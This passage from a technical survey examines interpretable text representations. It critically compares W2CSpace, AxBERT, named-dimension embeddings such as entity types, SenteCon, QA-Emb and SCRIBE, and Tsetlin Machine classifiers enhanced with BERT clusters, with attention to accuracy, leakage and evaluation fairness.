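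Real inputs are much larger. With 2,000 clusters, a 30-character sentence produces 60,000 distances. BERT's standard classifiers take these distances in place of BERT's usual features. For spelling correction, they choose a replacement for each character, and for sentiment classification, they choose one label for the whole text. Wang and Xie don't explain how they combine the distances for all the characters in a review to get that label.

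### Accuracy on spelling and sentiment

On SIGHAN15, Wang and Xie tested ten settings, five numbers of clusters with 50 coordinates and five with 100. The F1 score for correcting whole sentences ranged from 75.5 to 77.9. Plain BERT's 76.3 falls within that range, as do the scores they quote for SpellGCN and PLOME. The ten settings average 77.1, which is 0.8 points above BERT. For single characters, the best setting reached 89.8, which is 1.4 points above BERT but half a point below PLOME.

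The number of clusters had no consistent effect. With 50 coordinates, F1 rose from 75.5 at 500 clusters to 77.9 at 3,000. With 100 coordinates, it rose from 76.6 at 500 clusters to 77.8 at 2,000, then fell to 76.5 at 3,000. Wang and Xie say the merge matrix evens out the differences. They also report that 100 coordinates work better than 50 because the larger space scores higher on eight of the measures, but the average sentence-level correction score is nearly the same for both.

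The best result is hard to interpret because scores differ by up to 2.4 points between settings. Wang and Xie list only training and test sets, so the best setting is the one that happened to score highest on the test set. They also don't say whether plain BERT was trained as much as W2CSpace, which was trained for ten more epochs after the first fine-tuning and the training of the mapping network.

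The training recipe can matter more than the added structure. *Mixture of Small and Large Models for Chinese Spelling Check* reports that a plain BERT pre-trained on 34 million artificial sentences scores 79.1 on the original SIGHAN15, higher than W2CSpace in any setting. The best system in the paper's comparison, which combined a BERT-type corrector with a seven-billion-parameter language model, had reached 84.4 by mid-2025.

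Wang and Xie tested sentiment classification on 1,089 hotel reviews from ChnSenti and 10,000 social media posts from Weibo100K. They compared W2CSpace with MWA and HLG, two methods by Yanzeng Li and colleagues that add knowledge about Chinese words to a pre-trained model. MWA aligns attention with word boundaries, and HLG adds a graph of linguistic units. Both adjust a network that could classify without them, so the comparison is also between a backbone, W2CSpace, and two bypasses. The figures are percentages of texts classified correctly.

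| Model | ChnSenti | Weibo100K |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.72 | 97.31 |
| BERT with MWA | 95.34 | 98.14 |
| BERT with HLG | 95.83 | 98.17 |
| ERNIE with HLG | 95.83 | 98.22 |
| W2CSpace, lowest of 12 settings | 94.94 | 98.22 |
| W2CSpace, average of 12 settings | 95.41 | 98.27 |
| W2CSpace, highest of 12 settings | 95.87 | 98.31 |

Wang and Xie report beating the best earlier result by 0.04 points on 1,089 reviews, a difference of less than half a review. On Weibo the improvement is 0.09 points, or nine posts in ten thousand, though it is more consistent, since even the weakest setting ties with the best baseline. Wang and Xie took the comparison figures, apparently including plain BERT's, from the earlier papers, so differences in training could account for gaps of this size.

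W2CSpace appears to classify sentiment about as well as the bypasses do. This is a meaningful result for a backbone, because the model predicts entirely from the distances without losing accuracy. But both tests are easy for BERT, so a worse design might not score much lower. Wang and Xie also claim that W2CSpace generalises well, but they trained and tested each model on the same kind of text, so these results don't show how well it transfers to other kinds.

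### AxBERT and W2CSpace on SIGHAN15

AxBERT, the bypass, has a headline F1 of 81.7 for whole sentences, almost four points above the best setting of W2CSpace. The table below shows W2CSpace with 100 coordinates and 2,000 clusters, the combination Wang and Xie recommend for spelling, and the plain BERT from each paper. Detection measures whether a system found the errors, and correction measures whether it also repaired them.

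| F1 on SIGHAN15 | BERT in the AxBERT paper | AxBERT | BERT in the W2CSpace paper | W2CSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences, detection | 79.8 | 83.3 | 77.5 | 79.6 |
| Whole sentences, correction | 77.8 | 81.7 | 76.3 | 77.8 |
| Single characters, correction | 87.4 | 89.2 | 88.4 | 89.2 |

The two systems correct single characters equally well, but are 3.9 points apart on whole sentences. The plain BERTs show a similar mismatch. The one in the W2CSpace paper is a point better on characters but 1.5 points worse on sentences.

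Different scoring may explain part of this. The scoring method Wang and colleagues used for AxBERT seems to give results like the official SIGHAN tool's, with plain BERT's precision far above its recall. In the W2CSpace paper, BERT's precision and recall are almost equal (76.0 and 76.5), and Wang and Xie say they followed the evaluation of earlier work, including PLOME's. If the scoring programs did differ, the 81.7 and the 77.8 are not directly comparable.

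Comparing each system with its own BERT avoids most of that problem. AxBERT gains 3.9 points on whole sentences and 1.8 on characters, while W2CSpace gains 1.5 and 0.8. But AxBERT's training was also heavier. Wang and colleagues first pre-trained it on sentences with randomly replaced characters, a step Wang and Xie don't describe for W2CSpace, and trained its correction components for 30 epochs. AxBERT's training data also included the 2,339 sentences of the SIGHAN14 training set. For W2CSpace, Wang and Xie used the SIGHAN15 training set and the same large collection of artificial errors, according to the notes with their code, *W2CSpase for Interpretable Language Modeling* (2023).

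So the comparison is weak evidence that a backbone lowers accuracy relative to a bypass, and no evidence that it does so relative to the plain model. A fair test would train both systems on the same data for the same time, score them with the same program, and repeat each run several times. It would also test a version of each without the association table. Wang and Xie report no such version of W2CSpace, so its small gain could come from the extra training or the mapping network rather than the associations.

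### Swapping the clusters

Wang and Xie tested interpretability by reversing the clusters of the Weibo sentiment model. They measured each cluster's average distance to positive and to negative posts and ranked the clusters from most negative to most positive. Then they swapped the clusters' positions, so that the most positive took the place of the most negative, and reran the classifier without changing anything else.

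In the small example, swapping the centres at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) changes the distances for the character at (1, 0) from 0, 1 and 2 to 2, 1 and 0, and its score from 2 to −2. If the real model depends on its clusters in the same way, swapping them should reverse its classifications.

Across six settings, the verdict reversed for 96.62% to 99.90% of posts, and accuracy fell from about 98% to between 1.75% and 3.79%. If every verdict had reversed, accuracy would have been a little under 2%, because the model would have been right only on the posts it had originally got wrong.

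The share is higher than the 78% of corrections that Wang and colleagues could switch off in AxBERT, but the edits were very different. An AxBERT editor changes the link between two known characters and expects a particular correction to disappear. Wang and Xie rearranged every W2CSpace cluster at once, using the sentiment labels to decide where each should go. They did not test whether moving a single cluster changes the classifications a reader would expect it to change.

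Wang and Xie say the reversal shows convincingly that the knowledge from the association network is in the space and that the clusters are reasonable. The reversal is good evidence that the classifier depends on the clusters, which are its only input, but poor evidence about what the clusters mean. A classifier could take a weighted sum of a layer of unnamed numbers and call a text positive if the total is above zero. Changing the sign of every number would then reverse every classification, even though nobody could say what any of the numbers stands for. A mapping network trained only to reconstruct BERT's features, with no associations at all, might well pass the same test. Wang and Xie also caution that the share of reversals does not directly measure interpretability.

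### How transparent the backbone is

W2CSpace is a backbone by the two checks introduced earlier, but it is harder to justify calling it transparent. The classifier has no input without the distances, and no side channel bypasses them.

Like most readable backbones, W2CSpace depends on an opaque encoder. BERT and the mapping network determine where each character goes, and the distances only describe the result. W2CSpace's units also lack names, unlike those in a concept bottleneck.

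To interpret a cluster in W2CSpace, a person would have to collect the characters nearest to it, together with their sentences, and look for something in common. Wang and Xie publish no such list for any cluster. The number of clusters makes interpretation harder. They recommend 2,000 for spelling, although they argue that a large number runs against human judgement.

The merge matrix makes such a list less reliable. K-means places the centres according to the characters around them, but the matrix then moves them to suit the task. Wang and Xie mention no limit on the matrix's values. A negative value could move a centre from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), leaving the characters that formed the cluster furthest from it. The spaces also differ between tasks because each starts from a different fine-tuned BERT, so a person who had worked out the sentiment model's clusters would have to start again for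 spelling.

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that the distances make BERT's features more readable. Write ĉ for a character's direction in the space, that is, its coordinates scaled to length 1, and ûⱼ for the direction of cluster j. The cosine distance is then

Dⱼ = 1 − ĉ · ûⱼ

where the dot stands for multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. If the clusters point in enough different directions, these distances are just another way of writing ĉ. Take a character at (0.6, 0.8) and the three centres from before. Its distances are 0.4, 0.2 and 1.6. Subtracting the first two from 1 gives back 0.6 and 0.8, the original coordinates.

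A space with 100 coordinates needs only 100 suitable clusters for this, and every spelling model had at least 500. The distances therefore discard almost nothing except the length of the coordinate vector. If the classifier is a single layer that multiplies each distance by a weight wⱼ, its score for a character is

Σⱼ wⱼDⱼ = Σⱼ wⱼ − ĉ · (Σⱼ wⱼûⱼ)

The first sum is a constant and the last bracket is a single direction, so the clusters no longer act as separate units. The same classifier could have worked directly on the mapping network's unnamed coordinates. This may be why the number of clusters had so little effect on accuracy.

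The content of the coordinates therefore matters more than the distances, and the two losses favour different content. The alignment loss favours a layout based on associations, while the reconstruction loss favours coordinates that retain as much of BERT's features as possible, whether or not the associations account for them. In a layer of named units, information the names don't account for would count as leakage, but W2CSpace's training explicitly encourages the equivalent. This extra information probably helps explain why the model keeps BERT's accuracy.

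W2CSpace uses the readable association table only when training the mapping network, and afterwards computes its distances without it. By the earlier classification, the table is a bypass active only in training, attached to a backbone of unnamed clusters. AxBERT's users can edit the table and see the effect at once, whereas W2CSpace's users would have to retrain the mapping network. For this kind of knowledge, the bypass gives a person more to inspect and edit than the backbone does, the opposite of what one would expect from Wang and Xie's general argument.

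Wang and Xie also write that W2CSpace cannot directly handle the meaning of whole sentences or paragraphs, and that their experiments cover only some common tasks and pre-trained models. They plan to extend it to more tasks.

### Later use

No other group appears to have published a replication of W2CSpace or a system built on it. Replication should be feasible because Wang and Xie released scripts for every step from building the association table to the final classification, along with the table's weights and links to the training data. Researchers could also use these scripts to run the missing test, which is to train the mapping network without the alignment loss.

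Fanyu Wang's next paper in the same conference series, LePREC (Wang, Xiaoxi Kang and colleagues, 2026), takes a different approach to readable units. It identifies the legal issues in court cases. GPT-4o extracted the facts from 769 cases under Malaysia's Contract Act and proposed possible issues. Senior legal experts checked the proposals and found that only 62% were right. LePREC has a language model turn each case into questions and answers about factors that a lawyer might consider. A sparse linear model, which gives most factors a weight of zero, then uses the answers to classify each issue as relevant or not. LePREC did 30% to 40% better than language models such as GPT-4o and Claude used alone.

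LePREC is also a backbone, since its decision comes from the weighted answers. A language model still produces those answers in a way nobody can fully follow. But each unit is a question in ordinary words whose answer a lawyer could check against the case file, and W2CSpace's clusters can't be checked in a comparable way.

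## Embeddings whose dimensions have names

LePREC's questions only suit one kind of legal case. Other researchers have built more general embeddings in which every dimension has a name, so one readable vector can serve several tasks. If a task uses only that vector, the embedding is a backbone. Nobody has to work out afterwards what each dimension means, which was the problem with W2CSpace's clusters.

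### Entity types

Onoe and Durrett (2020), in *Interpretable Entity Representations through Large-Scale Typing*, represent an entity (a person, place or team, for example) by its probable types. BERT turns the mention and the surrounding words into a single vector h, and the model then computes

t = sigmoid(E × h)

E has one row of weights per type, so t has one value between 0 and 1 for each type. The values are separate probabilities and need not add up to one, since a person can be both an athlete and a politician.

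Most of the types are Wikipedia categories. Onoe and Durrett kept the 60,000 most frequent categories. Six million training examples came from hyperlinks, with the linked words labelled with the categories of the page they link to. Another two million came from the opening paragraphs of articles. Pronouns and common nouns rarely have links, so Onoe and Durrett trained a separate model for these on about 5,500 hand-labelled examples with 10,000 types.

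The model needs no further training for the tasks, because it only compares vectors by cosine similarity. Suppose it must decide whether "Spain" means the women's or the men's tennis team, using just three types: tennis team, women's, and Davis Cup (the men's competition). If the mention's vector is (0.9, 0.3, 0.6), with values invented for this example, its similarity is 0.76 to the women's team (1, 1, 0) and 0.94 to the men's (1, 0, 1), so the model picks the men's team.

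A person can see what went wrong and add a rule. If the text mentions the Fed Cup, the women's competition, the rule sets "women's" to 1 and "Davis Cup" to 0. The similarities become almost 1 and 0.47, and the answer changes. Onoe and Durrett studied errors and wrote 11 such rules, which raised accuracy on their development data from 85.3% to 87.0%. The gain might be smaller on text whose errors they had not studied.

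On a standard test of matching names in news articles to the right entities, the type vectors reached 84.8%. The best baseline, a classifier trained on BERT's unmodified vectors, reached 74.8%. On web text, the type vectors reached 75.6%, against 71.6% for the best baseline, which used an older language model, ELMo. On a third task, judging whether two mentions refer to the same thing, the type vectors scored 80.2%, against 80.6% for the smaller BERT and 81.5% for KnowBert, a version of BERT with added knowledge.

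These comparisons favour the type vectors somewhat, because plain BERT had no training on Wikipedia links or fine-tuning for the tasks. Fully trained systems reached about 95% on the news articles. A more telling comparison is between t and h, the vector from which the model computes t. When Onoe and Durrett applied cosine similarity directly to h in the third task, accuracy on the development data was 69.0%, against 80.1% for t. Since t can't contain more information than h, the gain came from the named dimensions, which arranged the information in a way that a simple comparison could use.

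Wikipedia's editors in effect chose most of these dimensions. If two entities share all their types, the model cannot tell them apart, even when the difference is clear to a reader. Many types can be removed for any one task with little loss. Keeping 1,000 of the 10,000 types lowered the score by 1.2 points in the third task, and keeping 5,000 of the 60,000 lowered it by 0.3 points on news. Losing the vocabulary of a whole field matters more. *Biomedical Interpretable Entity Representations* (2021) reports that the general representations did not transfer readily to biomedicine, and it introduces a new type system and training set to solve this. Training Onoe and Durrett's model took a week on one graphics processor (GPU), after which each vector needs only one pass through BERT.

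### Keeping the names during fine-tuning

The biomedical model has about 68,000 types and was trained on 37 million examples. In *Intermediate Entity-based Sparse Interpretable Representation Learning*, Garcia-Olano, Onoe and colleagues (2022) wanted to fine-tune it for particular tasks without losing the meaning of the types. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the encoder and the type layer to fit the new labels, and nothing in the loss ensures that the value for "neoplasm" still indicates neoplasms.

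Their system, ItsIRL, freezes both parts and adds a decoder, a three-layer network that turns the type scores back into an unnamed vector:

text → frozen encoder → frozen type scores → trainable decoder → answer

ItsIRL first trained the decoder to reconstruct the vector that PubMedBERT, a biomedical BERT, had computed before the type layer. For each task, it then fine-tuned only the decoder and the final classifier. Because the type scores were already fixed, the reconstruction loss could only change how the decoder used them, whereas in W2CSpace a reconstruction loss shapes the readable space itself.

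Garcia-Olano and colleagues tested ItsIRL on Cancer Genetics, where a model sorts terms from medical abstracts into 16 classes, and on BIOSSES, where it rates the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 4. The last column gives the average number of types with a score above 0.1 on BIOSSES.

| Model | Keeps its named types? | Cancer Genetics accuracy (%) | BIOSSES squared error | Active types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
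| Earlier type vectors, no fine-tuning | Yes | 87.5 | 5.05 | 8.1 |
| ItsIRL | Yes | 91.9 | 1.59 | 8.1 |
| ItsIRL, all parts fine-tuned | No | 95.7 | 1.15 | 780 |
| PubMedBERT, fine-tuned | Has none | 96.1 | 1.14 | – |

This supports Wang and Xie's claim that a backbone predicts less well, and is stronger evidence than anything in their own experiments. ItsIRL makes about twice as many errors as PubMedBERT on Cancer Genetics, although both start from the same kind of encoder. Nearly all the extra errors come from holding the types fixed, since the same network reaches 95.7% when fine-tuning can change the types. The BIOSSES results follow the same pattern, but that test set has only 20 sentence pairs.

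When the number of active types rose from 8 to 780, a person could no longer read the vector. The increase is less direct evidence that the types had lost their meanings. Checking this would require someone to compare the scores with the texts.

ItsIRL's decision is also only partly readable. A person can inspect the eight or so active types but not how the decoder combines them, and the decoder may use small differences in the scores that have little to do with the types' names (leakage). A single trained layer over the types would be easier to follow, but it reached only 68.1%. The earlier method reached 87.5%, so poor training may partly explain the low score.

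### Swapping types by hand

Garcia-Olano and colleagues next checked whether changing the values of the types would correct the model's 592 errors on the Cancer Genetics test set. They matched types to classes by simple text search, which found 357 types for "cell", 15 for "tissue" and only three for "pathological formation". For each error, they tried lowering the values of the wrongly predicted class's types, raising those of the correct class's types, and doing both.

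| Change to the types | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 91.48 |
| Lower the wrong class's types | 93.91 |
| Raise the correct class's types | 95.74 |
| Both | 95.68 |
| Best of the three for each kind of error | 96.78 |

The last figure is higher than PubMedBERT's 96.1%, but the comparison is unfair because the method uses the correct answer to decide which types to raise. Garcia-Olano and colleagues acknowledge that it requires knowing that a prediction is wrong and in what way. The result is better read as an intervention test. Raising the cell types corrected all 41 cases in which the model had mistaken a cell for a cancer, so the decoder responds to groups of types roughly as their names suggest. This test is more specific than W2CSpace's, which rearranged every cluster at once. But nobody tried raising an equally large random set of types or checked what the same edits would do to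 correct predictions.

The failures show the effect of missing dimensions. None of the three changes corrected any of the 14 cases where the model had mistaken a pathological formation for a cancer, and the search had found only three types.

Some names are also misleading. Garcia-Olano and colleagues added up the type scores of the correctly classified training examples in each class. The strongest types for "cancer" were sensible ones: "disease", "neoplasm" and "oncology". But the top ten for "organism" included "postmodernism" and "BBC". Wikipedia categories are noisy labels, and a dimension can learn something other than what its name suggests.

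### Lexicon categories

Psychologists have long used lexicons, which assign words to categories, to count how often each category occurs in a text. *SENTECON* (Lin and Morency, 2023) keeps the categories but replaces the counting. It uses either 52 topical categories from LIWC, which experts compiled for psychology, or the 194 categories of Empath, which a program built by expanding a few seed words per category.

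SenteCon uses MPNet, a language model similar to BERT, to embed every word in a category, then averages the vectors to get the category's centre. A new sentence's score for the category is the cosine similarity between its vector and that centre. A variant, SenteCon+, instead averages the vectors of sentences from the target field that contain the category's words. In both, a linear classifier predicts from the scores alone.

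The scores depend on context, unlike word counts. In a sentence about a clever person, "bright" came out closer to "intelligent" than to "shining". On short film reviews, SenteCon+ using the LIWC categories reached 88.0% accuracy, compared with 67.8% for LIWC word counts and 89.5% for a classifier on MPNet's own vectors. It was further behind the MPNet classifier on a seven-way test of emotions in dialogue from the television series *Friends*, at 54.6% against 58.9%. SenteCon without the adaptation scored 47.7% on that test, slightly worse than always guessing the most common emotion.

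Lin and Morency then fine-tuned MPNet for each task before computing the centres. SenteCon now matched fine-tuned MPNet, with both scoring 93.4% on short reviews and 95.1% on long ones. They describe this as interpretability without loss of performance, but their own human study weakens the claim. Six people rated each of 100 sentences on all 52 LIWC categories. With the pre-trained MPNet, SenteCon's scores agreed with these ratings better than word counts did, but with the fine-tuned MPNet they agreed less well than word counts.

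Lin and Morency say the reason isn't obvious. One possibility is that a linear classifier choosing between positive and negative reduces all 52 categories to one direction in MPNet's space, as happens with W2CSpace's distances. Fine-tuning for sentiment probably spreads sentences out along such a direction, and then almost any 52 reference points would let a classifier recover the label. A sentence's similarity to an unrelated category would mostly reflect the sentence's sentiment, and people would no longer recognise the category in the scores. As in ItsIRL, fine-tuning raised accuracy but made the names describe the dimensions less well. The damage is harder to notice here because the vector looks as tidy as before.

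SenteCon needs little compute, since each text takes one pass through MPNet and 52 or 194 comparisons. Users can also easily add a missing category by writing a list of words and averaging their vectors, whereas Onoe and Durrett's model would need retraining. Until then, the classifier can detect the missing quality only through related categories. Negation is a weakness, because the lexicon puts "happy" and "not happy" in the same category.

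### Answers to yes-or-no questions

A question can name a dimension more precisely than a single word can. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduces QA-Emb, an embedding in which each dimension is a language model's answer to a yes-or-no question about the input. For example, the dimension for "Does the input mention time?" is 1 if the model answers yes and 0 if it answers no. The paper uses these embeddings mainly to predict brain activity.

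Three people had listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories in a scanner that recorded activity at roughly 100,000 points in the brain. GPT-4 wrote 674 questions that might be relevant. For each word in a story, two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, answered the questions about the ten preceding words. A linear regression predicted the activity at each point from the answers, with delayed copies because the scanner's signal lags behind the words. Benara and colleagues scored the predictions by their correlation with the recordings for two stories kept out of training.

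The baseline, Eng1000, has 985 features, each measuring how often words occur near one particular word. These features are readable, but the encoding of a property such as "describes a place" is spread over many of them and depends little on how the words combine. A question can ask about that property directly. Benara and colleagues discarded redundant questions using a regression that penalises the number of features. The remaining 29 questions reached a correlation of 0.122, compared with 0.118 for all 985 Eng1000 features.

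That comparison comes from one participant, and the difference in accuracy is small. It is more impressive that a person can read the whole model in a minute. Its weights also made sense, since the question about physical settings mattered most in brain areas that earlier research had linked to places. Across all three participants, QA-Emb averaged 0.116, which was 26% better than Eng1000 and 5% better than BERT, but 7% worse than the best vectors from the Llama models.

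GPT-4 proposed these dimensions from the researchers' prompts, and the regression selected from them. If no question covers a property, two texts that differ only in that property get the same vector. Anyone can write the missing question, but a language model then has to answer it for every text already processed.

Computing the answers takes a lot of computation because each question normally needs its own call to the model. Benara and colleagues therefore trained RoBERTa to produce all 674 answers at once. It agreed with the original yes-or-no answers 88.5% of the time, and the average correlation fell only from 0.114 to 0.111. Changing more than one answer in ten thus hardly affected the predictions, so good predictions are weak evidence that the answers are right. On harder texts, the language models did little better than chance at deciding whether an input was about mathematics research.

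QA-Emb was much weaker at search. With 2,000 questions, it scored 0.45 on a scale where 1 means the right document always comes first. BM25, a standard word-matching method, scored 0.77. General questions rarely capture the specific name or term a user is searching for. Combining QA-Emb with BM25 raised the score to 0.80.

### Larger sets of questions

*A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) made the questions more specific. Its system, CQG-MBQA, groups similar texts and has a language model write questions that separate each group from its neighbours. For example, "Does it live in water?" is too broad to separate whales and dolphins from sharks and giraffes, but a question about echolocation works.

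Using GPT-4o-mini to answer 10,000 questions about each of the 8.8 million texts in a search collection would cost an estimated $244,551. An alternative that costs about $41 uses a frozen encoder to embed each text once, then a small trained classifier to answer each question from that vector. The classifiers reproduce the language model's answers with 96% accuracy, although specific questions get "no" for most texts, which may make high accuracy easier to reach. Each dimension is a probe on an opaque embedding. Its question is readable, but the classifier answers it from an embedding made without the question as input.

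Thousands of questions are also too many to read. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, November 2026) addresses this by dividing 6.8 million texts into 40 groups and splitting those repeatedly, which gives four levels of increasingly specific questions. The scores below are out of 100 and averaged over several datasets, and higher is better.

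| Embedding | Number of questions | Sentence similarity | Clustering | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-Emb questions with trained classifiers | – | 65.2 | 29.0 | 17.2 |
| CQG-MBQA, rerun by Oda and colleagues | 16,419 | 79.3 | 38.2 | 30.9 |
| Hierarchy, level 4 | 13,914 | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| Hierarchy, level 3 | 3,462 | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| Hierarchy, level 1 | 213 | 66.9 | 26.3 | 6.4 |
| BM25 word matching | None | – | – | 43.2 |
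| AnglE, opaque | None | 85.9 | 42.1 | 56.2 |
| OpenAI embedding, opaque | None | 82.3 | 43.1 | 58.0 |

The question-based embeddings are built on UAE-Large-V1, an encoder from the AnglE family, so comparing them with the AnglE row gives a fair estimate of what is lost by using questions. The loss is about 7 points on similarity, 4 on clustering and 25 on search. A backbone of named dimensions therefore loses little when the task depends on general topics, and much more when it depends on details that no question covers. Oda and colleagues took the scores for the opaque models from an earlier paper by Sun and colleagues, so the gap to the best current embeddings may be wider.

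A person would explain why two texts are similar by reading the questions that both answer with "yes". The hierarchy shortens this list by replacing specific questions with their more general parents, so a question about a genus of flies might become one about insects. The scores do not change, because the model still compares the specific answers. But the shorter explanation omits part of what the model computed and is sometimes wrong. For many pairs of levels, a language model judged that a little over two-thirds of the specific questions implied their parents. Oda and colleagues counted the questions a person would have to check but did not test whether people understood the results better.

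Other recent systems choose the dimensions differently. In *QIME*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) derive medical questions from an ontology, an organised vocabulary of medical concepts. They argue that earlier question-based methods overlook such specialist knowledge. *LDIR* (2025) uses example texts instead of questions. A program picks a small, varied set of texts, and each dimension measures how closely a new text is related to one of them. This makes the vectors much shorter, but a reader has to guess which aspect of the example text produced the similarity.

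### A fixed set of features

Neuroscientists have also drawn up fixed lists of features for the meanings of words. Binder and colleagues (2016) defined 65, including colour, movement and pleasantness, and had people rate 535 English words on them. *SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, October 2026) extends the ratings to words in context. For example, "knife" should score higher for harm in a sentence about an injury than in one about chopping vegetables. Four open language models rate each word from 0 to 6 on every feature, and the system averages their ratings.

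Kolling and colleagues checked SCRIBE's ratings against judgments they collected from 921 people. SCRIBE's correlation with the average human rating reached 75% to 81% of the noise ceiling, which is the highest correlation possible given how much the raters disagreed. SCRIBE also tended to rate features about a point lower than people did.

They then compared SCRIBE with a later, 35-question version of QA-Emb, using brain recordings of seven people listening to stories. The two predicted activity about equally well across the whole brain, but SCRIBE did better in the angular gyrus, an area associated with combining meanings. The ordinary contextual vectors of Llama 2 7B predicted brain activity better than SCRIBE did. Interpretable embeddings thus still predict slightly less well than opaque vectors, as they did with QA-Emb, even though the opaque vectors here come from a 2023 model.

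A fixed list of features makes results comparable between studies and with human ratings, but Kolling and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss aspects of meaning. Obtaining the features also takes a lot of computation, because 65 features and four models require 260 model calls for each content word.

Mapping BERT's vectors to the same 65 features takes far less work. Oda, Takamura and colleagues (2026) did this in *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features*, using a simple map trained on the 535 rated words. They ranked 37 words by how much their meanings had changed since the nineteenth century. The correlation with human rankings was 0.667 with the named features and 0.645 with BERT's own 768 numbers. With so few words, the difference means little, but reducing the vector to 65 readable numbers did not noticeably worsen the ranking. The features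 also showed how a word's meaning had changed. Between the 1910s and the 2000s, the pleasantness score for "terrific" rose and its fearfulness score fell.

*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) learns its dimensions instead of choosing them in advance. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's vectors into a much larger set of features, few of which are active at once. Together with a measure of how unexpected each sentence is, these features predict the brain responses of eight people to 200 sentences. The features can capture properties that no one thought to ask about, but they have no names until researchers work out what each one means after training.

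## Readable classifiers informed by a language model: logical rules and prototypes

ItsIRL's embedding has named dimensions, but the decoder that turns them into an answer is opaque. Other researchers start with a classifier that a person can follow, such as a set of logical rules or a comparison with known examples, and use a language model to supply the knowledge the classifier lacks.

### How a Tsetlin Machine classifies text

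A Tsetlin Machine, which Ole-Christoffer Granmo introduced in 2018, classifies texts with rules such as "soccer AND victory AND NOT election". Its input records which vocabulary words a text contains, but not their order. Each rule, or clause, is true only if the text meets all its conditions. Half of a class's clauses count as votes for the class and half as votes against it, and the class with the highest total wins:

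score for a class = true clauses for it − true clauses against it

If three clauses for sports and one against it are true, sports scores 2. If one clause for business is true and none against it are, business scores 1, so the machine picks sports. A person can read the five clauses that produced this result. The experiments below use a version in which some clauses count more than others.

The machine learns its clauses by moving counters called Tsetlin automata. Each clause has two counters for every word, one for the condition that the word is present and one for the condition that it is absent. A counter has 2N positions. The clause includes the condition when the counter is in the upper half and leaves it out when the counter is in the lower half. If N is 100 and the counter for the presence of "soccer" is at 100, one step up adds that condition to the clause.

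Two kinds of feedback move the counters. The first builds clauses that fit a class. When a clause is true of a training text from the class, the counters for conditions that the text meets each move up with probability (s − 1)/s, and the others move down with probability 1/s. When the clause is false, all its counters move down with probability 1/s. With s = 5, these probabilities are 80% and 20%, so the clause gradually gains conditions that often occur together and loses the rest. The second kind of feedback applies when a clause is true of a text from the wrong class. It raises the counters for conditions that the clause omits and the text fails, until one of them joins the clause and makes it false.

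These rules are readable but don't capture what words mean. A clause containing "soccer" does not help with a text that uses "football" unless the training texts connect the two. In *Enhancing Interpretable Clauses Semantically using Pretrained Word Representation*, Yadav, Jiao and colleagues (2021) therefore gave the machine extra words with similar meanings. They took these words from GloVe and word2vec, older embeddings that give a word the same vector in every context.

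### Adding keywords from BERT's clusters

Gao, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Clusters are All You Need*, replaced those static vectors with BERT embeddings. Without using the labels, they computed an embedding for each text in AG News, a collection of news articles, and grouped the embeddings into 200 clusters with k-means. They then trained a preliminary Tsetlin Machine to predict each text's cluster from its words. This machine's clauses contain only words that must be present, with no NOT conditions, as in "basketball AND winning AND team AND olympic".

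The counters also show which words matter most to a cluster. For each word, the program adds up its counter positions across the cluster's clauses. If "olympic" appears in three clauses with counters at 190, 180 and 170, it scores 540. The highest-scoring words become the cluster's keywords. Accuracy on AG News was highest with 20 keywords per cluster, and longer lists included words that did not fit.

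In the last stage, BERT assigns each labelled text to a cluster, and the program adds that cluster's keywords to the text's own words. An ordinary Tsetlin Machine, with NOT conditions, learns the labels from the longer list:

text → BERT → cluster → keywords

text's own words + keywords → Tsetlin Machine → label

One of the paper's examples is a sentence about a soccer team's victory. Its cluster adds the words "basketball", "winning" and "olympic", so clauses about sport in general can now apply to the sentence.

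The table gives the percentage of texts classified correctly. R8 and R52 are sets of Reuters news with 8 and 52 topics, and DBpedia comes from Wikipedia.

| Model | AG News | R8 | R52 | New York Times | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Tsetlin Machine | 88.34 | 96.16 | 84.62 | 88.50 | 98.20 |
| With GloVe words | 90.12 | 97.50 | 89.14 | 90.32 | 98.42 |
| With BERT-base clusters | 94.12 | 97.88 | 95.44 | 93.41 | 98.98 |
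| With BERT-large clusters | 94.80 | 97.92 | 95.27 | 93.72 | 99.10 |
| BERT-base | 94.75 | 97.49 | 94.26 | 93.83 | 99.29 |
| BERT-large | 95.71 | 98.28 | 94.32 | 94.82 | 99.38 |

On AG News, the BERT-large clusters closed almost 90% of the gap between the plain machine and BERT-large. On R52, the combined system classified about 24 more of the 2,568 test texts correctly than BERT-large did. That lead is uncertain because the BERT figures for R52 come from an earlier paper with its own training setup.

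The reported margins of error cannot show which differences are reliable. Gao, Yadav and colleagues give ±0.64 for the BERT-large clusters and ±0.71 for the BERT-base clusters on each of the five datasets, but separate experiments on such different datasets are very unlikely to produce identical margins.

BERT-large's accuracy on AG News was 92.52% with 50 clusters, 94.80% with 200 and 90.82% with 500. According to the paper, a few large clusters give little information about a text, while many small ones split related texts and make the keywords harder to learn. The paper lists only training and test sets, so the choice of 200 may have been informed by the test results.

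All the clusters came from AG News, yet they also helped on the other four datasets. The error rate fell from 15.4% to 4.7% on R52, where many topics have few training texts, and from 1.8% to 0.9% on DBpedia, which isn't news. This is some evidence that knowledge in a readable form can transfer. But the final machine was trained separately on each dataset's labels, so the results don't show how a finished classifier would do on unfamiliar text.

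### What the added words mean

The keywords are less transparent than they look. A clause such as "soccer AND basketball" may be true of the text about the soccer victory, although the text never mentions basketball. Every text in a cluster gets the same keywords, so together they give the final machine little information beyond which of the 200 clusters BERT assigned the text to. This is a form of leakage. AG News has only four classes, so the cluster alone may almost determine the label. Giving the machine a cluster number instead of the keywords would show how much the words contribute.

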